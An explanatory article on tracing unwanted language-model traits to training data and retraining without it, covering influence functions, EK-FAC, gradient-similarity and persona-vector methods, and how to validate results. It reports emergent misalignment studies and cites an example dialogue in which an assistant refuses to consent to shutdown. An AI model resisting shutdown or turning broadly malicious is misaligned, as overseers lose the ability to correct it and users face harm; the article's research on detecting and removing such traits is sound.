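# Tracing an unwanted trait in a language model to its training data and retraining without that data

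## What it means to trace a trait to training data and retrain without it

A large language model learns its behaviour from the text its developers train it on. If the finished model has an unwanted habit, one possible repair is to find the training examples behind it, remove or correct them, and repeat that part of the training. The search is called training data attribution, a term that covers any method of estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Removing the selected examples and repeating the training is usually called filter and retrain.

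A trait, or disposition, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as agreeing with the user about everything. A single bad answer, such as one misstated drug dose, is an error rather than a trait. Developers instil some traits on purpose, and the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), a lecture on that practice, lists deleting stock phrases such as "Certainly" from training data among the ordinary tools. It is harder to start with an unwanted trait and find the data that produced it.

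Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied this problem in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models. They compared the model before and after one late stage of training and grouped the changes in its answers by the training examples they most resembled. In one group, the earlier version refused harmful requests that the later version fulfilled. Further tests found that the later version complied about 7 percent of the time when a harmful request ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", but seldom complied without the instruction. That stage had used 378,341 training examples. The maintainer of such a model has to choose whether to delete some of those examples, correct them, or leave the data alone and patch the finished model. Ai2 (2026),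 in an account of research on its models, warns that training which improves a model overall can weaken a safeguard in one context or strengthen a behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations, and the result is called a base model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Some developers add mid-training on curated text that is closer to the later tasks. For OLMo 3, mid-training used 100 billion tokens (word fragments), many of them from mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it on dialogues with users.

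Post-training takes several forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes it as the most common step immediately after pre-training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses examples that each contain a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer, and trains the model to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The harmful compliance in OLMo 2 came from a DPO stage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores each one, so there is no fixed set of example answers to search. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, point out that a single number carries far less information than a written answer.

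Distillation is a matter of who writes the examples: a teacher model produces the answers and a student model trains on them. OLMo 3 learned in its SFT stage from answers that two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*

Researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to reduce the compute needed for post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The rank is the width of the thin matrices and limits how much the training can change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000, or roughly 3 percent as many. The saving matters because testing each guess about the data requires a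 training run. However, it also means that many filtering experiments only approximate a developer's full training, and a failure in such an experiment may not carry over.

Developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage so that they can repeat one stage without repeating everything before it.

### The repair, step by step

Rosser and Lee, working in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ran the whole procedure on OLMo 3. To measure each trait, they first wrote 100 test questions and a rubric. An LLM judge (a language model that scores text against a written rubric) then scored the model's answers. One trait was a habit of validating the user's feelings. Its rubric ranged from −5, for an answer that deals only with the facts, to +5, for an answer that says outright "your feelings are valid".

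Researchers then score the training data, which had about 25,000 examples in one study. They can have an LLM judge read each example and apply the rubric. Or they can use a probe, which is a simple classifier or direction in the model's internal activations that signals the trait, or an influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one example weighed slightly more or less in training.

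The developer then removes or alters the highest-scoring examples. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10 percent and, in a second pass, the top 25 percent. Altering an example can do more than removing it. If the accepted answer in a DPO pair complies with a harmful request, deleting the pair only stops it from teaching compliance, while swapping the two answers trains the model to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri tried both. Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept the prompts and replaced the original answers with another model's. When the trait was a tendency to use bold type, Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training text.

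Retraining uses the original settings and starts from the checkpoint where the stage originally began, because the finished model already has the trait. This step is expensive. It took most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project, even though they trained a rank-64 adapter on a 1 percent sample of the data. Xiao and Aranguri repeated the full DPO stage for each variant, which is partly why they examined one behaviour thoroughly instead of several superficially. The developer then asks the new model the test questions, and the judge marks the answers by the same rubric.

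A developer could instead suppress the trait in the finished model, either by steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while it runs, or by briefly training the model further on good examples. Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred benign examples to restore normal behaviour in a model they had made broadly harmful, which takes far less compute than repeating a training stage. Steering recovered less in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where it reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers from about two fifths to more than a fifth. Suppression leaves the data unchanged, so the next model trained on them may pick up the same trait, and the developer learns little about where it came from. Filtering the data and retraining aims to produce a model that never acquires the trait.

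### What counts as success

A lower trait score after retraining is not enough, because deleting a large part of almost any dataset changes the model. In one test Rosser and Lee mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts, and a random deletion of half the data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7 to 13.9 percent. Hence the random-removal baseline: delete the same number of examples at random, retrain in the same way, and compare. Let D be the training set, S the selected examples, R a random set of the same size, and b the trait score of the model that comes out of training. The effect that attribution can claim is

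b(D without R) − b(D without S),

with both runs starting from the same checkpoint. If this difference is near zero, the ranking of the examples did no better than chance, however far the trait fell.

Two runs on identical data also differ, because the random seed sets such things as the order of the examples. The difference should therefore hold on average over several seeds. Wang and colleagues trained each of their SFT models with three seeds. Xiao and Aranguri computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, which accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Their random removals give a rough idea of the noise. Deleting 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs led to harmful answers in 6.8, 8.2 and 6.7 percent of cases, against 7.6 percent for the baseline. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a summary of the work by Aranguri's employer, Goodfire,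 identifies that baseline as a fresh run on the unmodified data. On this evidence, a gap of about one percentage point between two methods means little.

The test prompts must be different from the ones that guided the scoring, or the improvement may be limited to those prompts. Xiao and Aranguri built their probe from 150 prompts that another model had generated for the purpose, and measured the result on a separate set of 120 prompts from real user conversations, with 100 answers to each.

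A model can also lose a trait by getting worse at everything. To check for this, Xiao and Aranguri reran tests of mathematical reasoning, instruction following and needless refusals of safe requests. Rosser and Lee asked a judge whether each answer was usable and in the role of an assistant. In one of their runs, the model seemed to have lost its habit of citing ethical frameworks after a probe-based removal, but it scored like the mid-training checkpoint on all the other traits too, because the fine-tuning had barely turned it into an assistant.

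Checking the retrained model with the same probe that found the data gives only weak evidence that the trait is gone. Suppose a developer builds a probe for flattery, deletes the training examples with the highest readings, retrains, and gets low readings from the same probe on the new model. Those low readings were almost guaranteed, because the deleted examples were the ones that pushed the model along the direction the probe measures. Without them, the model moves less in that direction whether or not it flatters less. If the probe misses some form of flattery, such as praise within a technical answer, then examples of that form stayed in the data, and the final check will miss their effect too. The developer also fitted the probe to the old model, and the retrained model may represent flattery along a different direction.

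Only the model's behaviour can show whether retraining removed the trait. The test needs fresh prompts and a judge that reads the answers without using the probe. Xiao and Aranguri tested this way and compared their judge with human labels. An LLM judge can have a milder version of the same fault when researchers use one rubric for both the data and the answers, as Rosser and Lee did, though with a different judge model for each. Probes are still useful for audits. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their tests of sampled answers did, and they propose using such features as an early warning.

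### Emergent misalignment and personas

Many experiments on this repair use emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to prompts unrelated to code, even to remarks like "I am bored". Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power. Their grader is stricter than the original one, so the percentages in different papers are not directly comparable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad yet uneven across test questions.

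The leading explanation relies on personas, which are bundles of traits that a model represents together, so that evoking some of them evokes the rest. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters in pre-training because it has to predict their words. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a decent person in other respects, so training on such examples makes the Assistant's character worse in those respects too. This would also explain why the broad effect doesn't appear when the training prompt openly asks for insecure code, since the same answers are then evidence only of obedience.

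Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, give the account some causal support: by steering single persona features, they could make aligned models misaligned and mostly realign misaligned ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the persona framework may describe a correlation rather than a mechanism, and Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how complete the account is. If the account is even roughly right, attribution is harder, because the examples that cause a trait need not resemble it. For example, a search for training examples that express a wish to harm people would miss insecure code, which expresses no such wish.

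### Three ways the repair can fail

When a trait survives filtering and retraining, the developer may have removed the wrong examples because the scoring method ranked them above the ones that caused the trait. An experimenter who planted the bad data can check this by removing exactly the planted examples. If the trait then disappears, the scoring was at fault. In ordinary training data, the examples that cause a trait are not labeled, so a developer can instead train on the selected examples alone, or add them to a dataset that does not produce the trait, and see whether the trait appears. *Concept Influence* (2026) includes such a test on datasets with known harmful content, where training on only the top-ranked examples made the trait stronger.

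Removing the highest-scoring examples can also fail because the remaining examples teach the same trait. If any 5,000 of the 25,000 examples were enough to produce the trait, removing the top 10 percent would change nothing, even if every score were accurate. Google DeepMind's team notes that attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, so they suit traits that depend on a few examples rather than traits that any large enough subset teaches. The remaining data may contain mild forms of the trait that no filter catches, or a general manner that comes from the teacher model. A developer can test for this by training only on data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as coding problems, and checking whether the trait appears.

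The trait may also come from an earlier stage of training, in which case the starting checkpoint already contains it and deleting later data won't remove it. The later data may also not show how to behave in some situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training. Comparing checkpoints helps locate the origin. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied only SFT to two pre-trained Gemini models and compared them with the production versions. Their scores on safety tests were remarkably similar, which makes reinforcement learning an unlikely source of those properties in Gemini but doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pre-training.

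A trait from another training stage can be hard to distinguish from one that the remaining SFT examples teach. Both descriptions are true if the trait belongs to a persona that formed in pre-training and that almost any assistant-like example evokes. In that case, a better ranking of the SFT data would not help. The developer would have to change the pre-training data or use SFT examples that evoke a different persona.

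## How influence functions and other methods score training examples

A filter removes the right examples only if the scores identify them. Ideally, each example's score would be the change in the trait after retraining the model without that example. For 25,000 examples, this would take 25,000 training runs, and most of the changes would be too small to distinguish from variation between random seeds. Attribution methods replace this experiment with calculations that need less compute, and they differ in what they give up to reduce it.

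### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, into machine learning. The method uses calculus to work out where the model's weights would settle if a training example counted slightly more, rather than if it were deleted.

Write θ for the model's weights, a list of p numbers, and z₁ to zₙ for the n training examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ fits the example z. For a language model it is minus the log probability that the model gives to the example's text. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss

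R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

The gradient ∇R(θ) is a list of p slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which R changes as that weight increases. At the minimum every slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The slopes are zero at the new minimum too:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

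Because Δ is small, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is close to ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how each slope changes as each weight changes. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ remains. In the other term, replacing ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) with ∇L(z, θ̂) causes an error of a small number times a small number, so the derivation ignores it. That leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂),

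where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

The last step goes from weights to behaviour. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability of a particular flattering answer. When the weights move by Δ, f changes by about ∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ, which means multiplying each slope of f by the movement of the matching weight and adding up the products. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

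I(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The influence I(z) is minus the behaviour gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the example's gradient. Deleting an example removes its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and the predicted change in f is −I(z)/n. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes the effect for a classifier with scores of this sign, where deleting a positively scored example should lower the model's confidence in its answer and deleting a negatively scored one should raise it.

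Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. If an example pushes the weights in a direction that would raise the loss on many other examples, those examples limit how far the weights move, and the influence is small. If the direction hardly affects the other examples, the same push moves the weights much further. Examples that the model fits badly also tend to have more influence because their gradients are larger, so a few outliers can dominate a ranking.

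The formula is only approximate, as a model with a single weight shows. The weight θ is one guess for all of the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)². The best guess is the mean, 2. The slope of the loss for the 10 is θ − z = 2 − 10 = −8, and the second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. If the behaviour of interest is the guess itself, the influence of the 10 is −1 × 1 × (−8) = 8. The predicted change from deleting the 10 is −8/5 = −1.6, which moves the guess from 2 to 0.4. The actual new guess is 0, the mean of the four remaining numbers, so the formula underestimates the change.

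The formula therefore gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size by a fifth. The error comes from the term that the derivation ignored. With all five examples, the loss has an average curvature of 1. Deleting one example lowers the curvature to 0.8 on the same scale. Dividing 1.6 by 0.8 gives 2, the true change, but the formula keeps the old curvature. With 6,000 numbers instead of five, deleting one would cause an error of less than 0.02 percent of the change. The error grows again when a filter deletes a large share of the data at once, and a language model's loss also lacks the constant curvature of this example.

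### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

The Hessian H of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries and would take up about 100 exabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it is even less feasible, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. To reduce the work, researchers compute the product H⁻¹∇f once, since it depends only on the behaviour, and then combine it with the gradient of each training example. Koh and Liang estimated this product iteratively without writing down H. On a large network the iteration can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process has to be repeated for each new behaviour.

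Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a paper from Anthropic, used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which George and colleagues had devised in 2018 to speed up training. It simplifies the Hessian in four steps:

1. Replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed in a straight line as the weights change. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number called damping. The inverse of this matrix always exists, whereas H may have no inverse, or may curve downwards in places, when training stopped before reaching a minimum.
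2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, much smaller matrix.
3. Split each layer's matrix in two. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the slopes at its outputs. Assuming that these vary independently, an M-by-M matrix of input statistics and a P-by-P matrix of slope statistics are enough. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million.
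4. Correct the curvature values. The two small matrices define a set of directions in the space of the layer's weights, M × P in all. Instead of inferring the curvature along each direction from the small matrices, EK-FAC measures it on sampled gradients and stores one number per direction.

Multiplying a gradient by the inverse then divides each of its components by λ plus the curvature along that component's direction. This shrinks the components that vary strongly across the whole dataset and leaves the unusual ones relatively large. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it only once per model.

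Replacing H with G + λI also changes what the score means. Earlier work by Bae and colleagues showed that influence estimates for neural networks often match real retraining poorly. They better match how the finished model would change if it trained a little on the extra example, with a penalty on drift in its other outputs or its weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of the model during training. This is a limitation for filter and retrain, which goes back to an earlier checkpoint and follows a new path from there.

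With EK-FAC, most of the computation goes into calculating the gradient of every candidate example. Searching a whole pre-training corpus would take as much computation as pre-training. In some searches, Grosse and colleagues first used word overlap to select 10,000 candidates per query, which they admit misses links between passages with few words in common. In others, they compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, then scored the candidates for all those queries in a single pass over the data.

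### Influential passages for an answer about being shut down

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four pre-trained models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, searching at least 10 million passages for most of their queries. One query was a dialogue in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would like to continue existing and learning.

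For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One concerned an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the query but resembled it in theme. The highest-ranked passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks the departing crew why they cannot stay. Another described a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. A search limited to passages that shared words with the query found a monologue in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue with one another. From this query and similar ones, the researchers concluded that the model was imitating descriptions of such behaviour in its training data rather than planning.

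That conclusion does not fully cover the final assistant, because the four models were smaller than the one that gave the answer and had not gone through post-training. The results can help explain how a model becomes able to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it. The calculation also left out the attention weights. The published examples generally omit passages whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether their influence came from an error in the method or from a real effect.

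Two other findings matter for repairing a model by deleting data. First, influence was spread over many passages. On the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries plotted on the largest model, no single passage scored above 1, the level at which one extra copy would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. Second, the scores depended on word order. A passage scored substantially only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing them brought the influence close to zero.

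A trait covers many prompts, so f has to combine many answers. In a 2026 study from the research group EleutherAI, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, took models that they had made broadly harmful by fine-tuning on bad advice. They sampled 10 answers to each of 44 test questions, and an LLM judge scored every answer for misalignment. Their behaviour gradient is

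∇f = sum over answers of (s − s̄) × ∇log p(answer),

where s is the answer's misalignment score and s̄ is the average score for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count with opposite signs. Whatever they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels, and what remains is the difference between a harmful and a harmless answer.

### Gradient similarity: TracIn, LESS and TRAK

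Computing the curvature is optional. If the identity matrix replaces H, the influence reduces to a product of two gradients, and a simple argument about training supports using it. One training step on example z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z). That step changes the loss on a test example z′ by about −η∇L(z′)ᵀ∇L(z), so training on z lowers the loss on z′ when the two gradients point the same way. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this up over checkpoints saved during training:

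TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints t of ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ∇L(z′, θₜ).

TracIn needs the saved checkpoints and one gradient per example at each of them. Examples with large gradients can dominate the scores whatever their content, so many researchers divide by the gradients' lengths, which gives the cosine similarity. Paulo and colleagues simplified the method further by using only the final checkpoint and only the LoRA adapter's gradients, which they compressed with random projections. They found that this largely agreed with EK-FAC and ran much faster.

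LESS, from Xia and colleagues (2024), accounts for the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients, so the raw gradient is a poor guide to the step that training actually takes. The LESS score is

LESS(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints t of ηₜ cos(∇L(z′, θₜ), Adam(∇L(z, θₜ))),

where Adam(·) stands for the rescaled gradient. Xia and colleagues designed it to select instruction-tuning data for a target task. It also works on LoRA gradients, which keeps the cost down, but it needs the optimiser's running statistics.

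TRAK, from Park and colleagues (2023), keeps a form of curvature and makes it small. It multiplies each example's gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses billions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. Call the compressed gradient φ(z), and let Φ be the table of these for the whole training set. Then

TRAK(z, z′) = φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct answer for z. The gradients here are those of the log-odds of the correct answer. ΦᵀΦ does the job of the Hessian with a few thousand rows instead of billions, and the factor 1 − p reduces the score of examples that the model already gets right. For more stable scores TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets, which adds the cost of training them.

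Gradient methods can find examples with the same type of answer even when the wording differs. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbours of individual training examples under several scoring methods. Under plain gradient similarity, examples that solved a problem in steps tended to have neighbours that did the same. Refusals of unsafe requests were close to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because in both the model declines to do what the user asked. Curvature can still matter. On the 810-million-weight model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top passages under a plain gradient product had no noticeable relationship to the query, while those under EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

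### Datamodels and MAGIC

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn the effect of each example from actual retraining. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure the behaviour f. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the result from the membership of the subset:

f(S) ≈ w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples i in S.

The coefficient wᵢ is the score of example i. The method doesn't use gradients or assume that training reached a minimum. However, it needs a very large number of training runs, since a dataset of 25,000 examples has 25,000 coefficients to estimate. A penalty that favours coefficients of zero reduces the number of runs, but still leaves more than a developer could afford for a large language model. An example gets a high score if its presence measurably changed the outcome, whether or not its text resembles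 the behaviour. If several examples teach the same thing, each one's coefficient is smaller, because the others often make up for its absence.

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), gets its scores from a single training run by differentiating through all of it. Give every training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1. The final model then depends on these weights through every update of the run, and the score is the derivative

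MAGIC(i) = ∂f(θ_final(w))/∂wᵢ, evaluated where all the weights are 1.

Computing this derivative means replaying the run and working backwards from the finished model to the starting checkpoint. This avoids both the assumption of a minimum and the approximate Hessian, and it accounts for when each example appeared during training. It takes several times as much compute as the training run for each behaviour, and the run must be exactly repeatable and smooth enough to differentiate. The scores favour examples that mattered in that particular run, with its seed and data order. Like an influence function, the derivative describes the effect of a very small change in weight, and deleting many examples is a much larger change.

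### Persona vectors and probe directions

A developer can also check whether an example's text activates the trait inside the model, without estimating the effect of training on it. Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with persona vectors. They collect answers that show a trait and answers that don't, average the model's internal activations over each group at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first. Activations further along the resulting direction, v, are associated with more of the trait.

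The simplest score, the vector filter, is vᵀa(x, y), where a(x, y) is the activation when the model reads the training prompt x with its training answer y. It needs only one forward pass per example and no gradients, and a developer can run it on the starting checkpoint before any fine-tuning. But it can be misleading when the model already behaves that way. If a model already flatters users, then one more flattering example activates v strongly and teaches the model almost nothing. Chen and colleagues' projection difference corrects for this by subtracting the activation for the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt:

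vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

The correction means generating an answer to every prompt in the dataset, which is slower.

*Concept Influence* (2026) connects these scores to influence functions. Its own method uses Koh and Liang's formula with f set to the activation along v, so the query is the general concept rather than a specific text. It then simplifies this method in steps to derive the scores that need less compute. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, drops the terms that translate between weights and activations, and replaces the gradient with the difference between two activations. Leaving out the model's own answer then gives the vector filter. Each step removes some information about what training on the example would do, and the final score only measures how strongly the example expresses the concept.

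Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with projection difference, and close to 1,170 seconds with either the standard influence function or Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Scoring the 378,341 preference pairs behind the harmful compliance in OLMo 2 would take about six hours with the vector filter and about five days with influence functions, if the pairs were similar in length to those examples.

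The two kinds of query also find different examples. One fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and its answer mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the influential training data using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. The groups found with the standard influence function concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those found with Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single illustrative answer, but it shows how an influence function can give high scores to examples related to incidental content in the query text. Scores based on a direction depend instead on the trait being visible in the training example, and the vector filter did badly where it wasn't, as with wrong answers to mathematics problems.

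### Scoring with an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no weights, gradients or activations from the model under repair. The judge, often a larger model, reads each example once. The probabilities behind its verdicts can also provide finer scores than the verdicts alone. Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, on data in which every example was bad advice. It labelled them all unsafe, so the researchers ranked them by the probabilities behind the label. *Concept Influence* measures traits with a related technique, which averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it.

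A judge finds examples that visibly show the trait as the rubric describes it. Its selections are easy to explain, and they are accurate when the examples that cause a trait also show it. But a judge gives an example the same score regardless of which model is trained on it. Paulo and colleagues found that models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, whereas the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

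### Checking the scores

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct check on influence estimates. Koh and Liang retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with one training image removed at a time. For the 500 images with the largest predicted effects, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a neural network with 2,616 weights that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 on the 100 most influential images. This result is weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

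Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, use a cheaper check called the linear datamodeling score. Draw random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, retrain on each, and measure the behaviour. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the result. Then compare the order of the predictions with the order of the results:

LDS = rank correlation between [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)] and [sum of scores in S₁, …, sum of scores in Sₘ].

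A value of 1 means the scores put all the subsets in the right order. Unlike deleting single examples, this measure tests how scores add up across many examples. It still requires hundreds of retrained models, as Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models.

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC without retraining the model. They compared its estimates with the quantity it approximates, which is the effect of a little extra training near the finished model. EK-FAC matched that quantity about as well as the much slower iterative method did, and better than a plain gradient product. This shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that the quantity predicts the effect of a full retraining.

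Researchers who plant harmful examples in the training data can count how many of them the scores find. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. No method was best on every task, and for some applications an LLM classifier matched or beat attribution. Counting takes little compute, but it treats all harmful examples as equal causes. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.71 percent for EK-FAC. But when they filtered the data and retrained, WildGuard worked no better than EK-FAC.

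The test closest to the actual repair is to filter the data by score, retrain, and compare the result with removing examples at random. Paulo and colleagues ran each filtering experiment 12 times, using four random initialisations and three data orders. They also sorted the data by score, split it into ten equal parts, and trained a separate model on each. This shows whether the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking or only at its two ends.

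### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth, at the University of Vienna, compared 12 scoring methods to see how similar they are, rather than which is best. The methods use loss gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate text models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned each of seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, separately on five datasets that included general instructions, mathematics, code and reading comprehension. For each of the 35 resulting models, they analysed 1,000 randomly chosen training documents.

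Methods from different families agreed little, and this held across models and datasets. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding similarity was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other with more than 75 percent accuracy. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65 percent. Agreement within the gradient family also depended on the data. On the general instruction dataset, Adam-rescaled gradients and a Hessian-based score predicted each other with only 56 percent accuracy.

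Schoenegger and Roth found that plain gradient scores predicted the Hessian-based score well, although their rank correlation with it was very low. They take this to mean that two methods can agree on the relative importance of pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. A simpler explanation may be that their test fits a new classifier for every query, with a single score difference as its only input. The classifier can learn little beyond whether to follow the sign of that difference or reverse it, so a method that ranks documents in exactly the reverse order of another still counts as a perfect predictor of it. A developer who filtered by the reversed ranking would delete the wrong documents.

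The comparison is also narrower than the range of methods a developer might use. Its Hessian-based score used a different approximation from EK-FAC, it included neither persona vectors nor an LLM judge, and its queries were single documents rather than traits. *Concept Influence* covers some of what it left out. Across four datasets for emergent misalignment, the scores that used a persona direction mostly correlated more strongly with one another than the gradient-free ones did with standard influence functions. Concept Influence and the standard influence function handle the Hessian in the same way, but their correlation was only between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the datasets and weaker on the fourth, so changing the query from a specific answer to a direction was enough to change much of the ranking.

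Low agreement matters most when a developer uses a fast method to shorten the list before running a slower one. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both from the same family. By that advice, gradient similarity is a reasonable first pass before EK-FAC, but a word-overlap search is a poor one because it is likely to discard examples that EK-FAC would have ranked near the top.

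## Why a trait can survive the removal of its most influential examples

An influence score describes the effect of one example, but filtering removes hundreds or thousands at once. A trait can therefore survive retraining even if every score is accurate. This could happen because the combined effect of the removed examples differs from the sum of their individual effects, because many of the remaining examples teach the same thing, because each source matters less as datasets grow, or because a broad trait is easier to learn than a narrow one.

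### The effects of examples do not add up

The model with a single weight, which makes one guess for a whole list of numbers, shows the problem. If the numbers are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the best guess is their mean, 4. Each 10 has a slope of 4 − 10 = −6 and therefore an influence of 6, so deleting it should lower the guess by 6/5 = 1.2. Adding the two effects gives a predicted guess of 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 after both tens are deleted, but the best guess for the remaining numbers is 0.

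Part of the error comes from the influence formula, since deleting one ten actually lowers the guess by 1.5. But measuring each single deletion exactly would still give the wrong prediction. Doubling 1.5 predicts that deleting both tens lowers the guess by 3, to 1. The guess actually falls to 0, because deleting the second ten lowers it by 2.5 when the first is already gone. A list with one score per example can't represent this dependence.

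In this example the sum has the right sign but is too small. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how often that happens. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training points, mostly from points that resembled each other, so that deleting a group would change the model a lot. The summed influences were often far too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between a group's summed influence and its actual effect after retraining.

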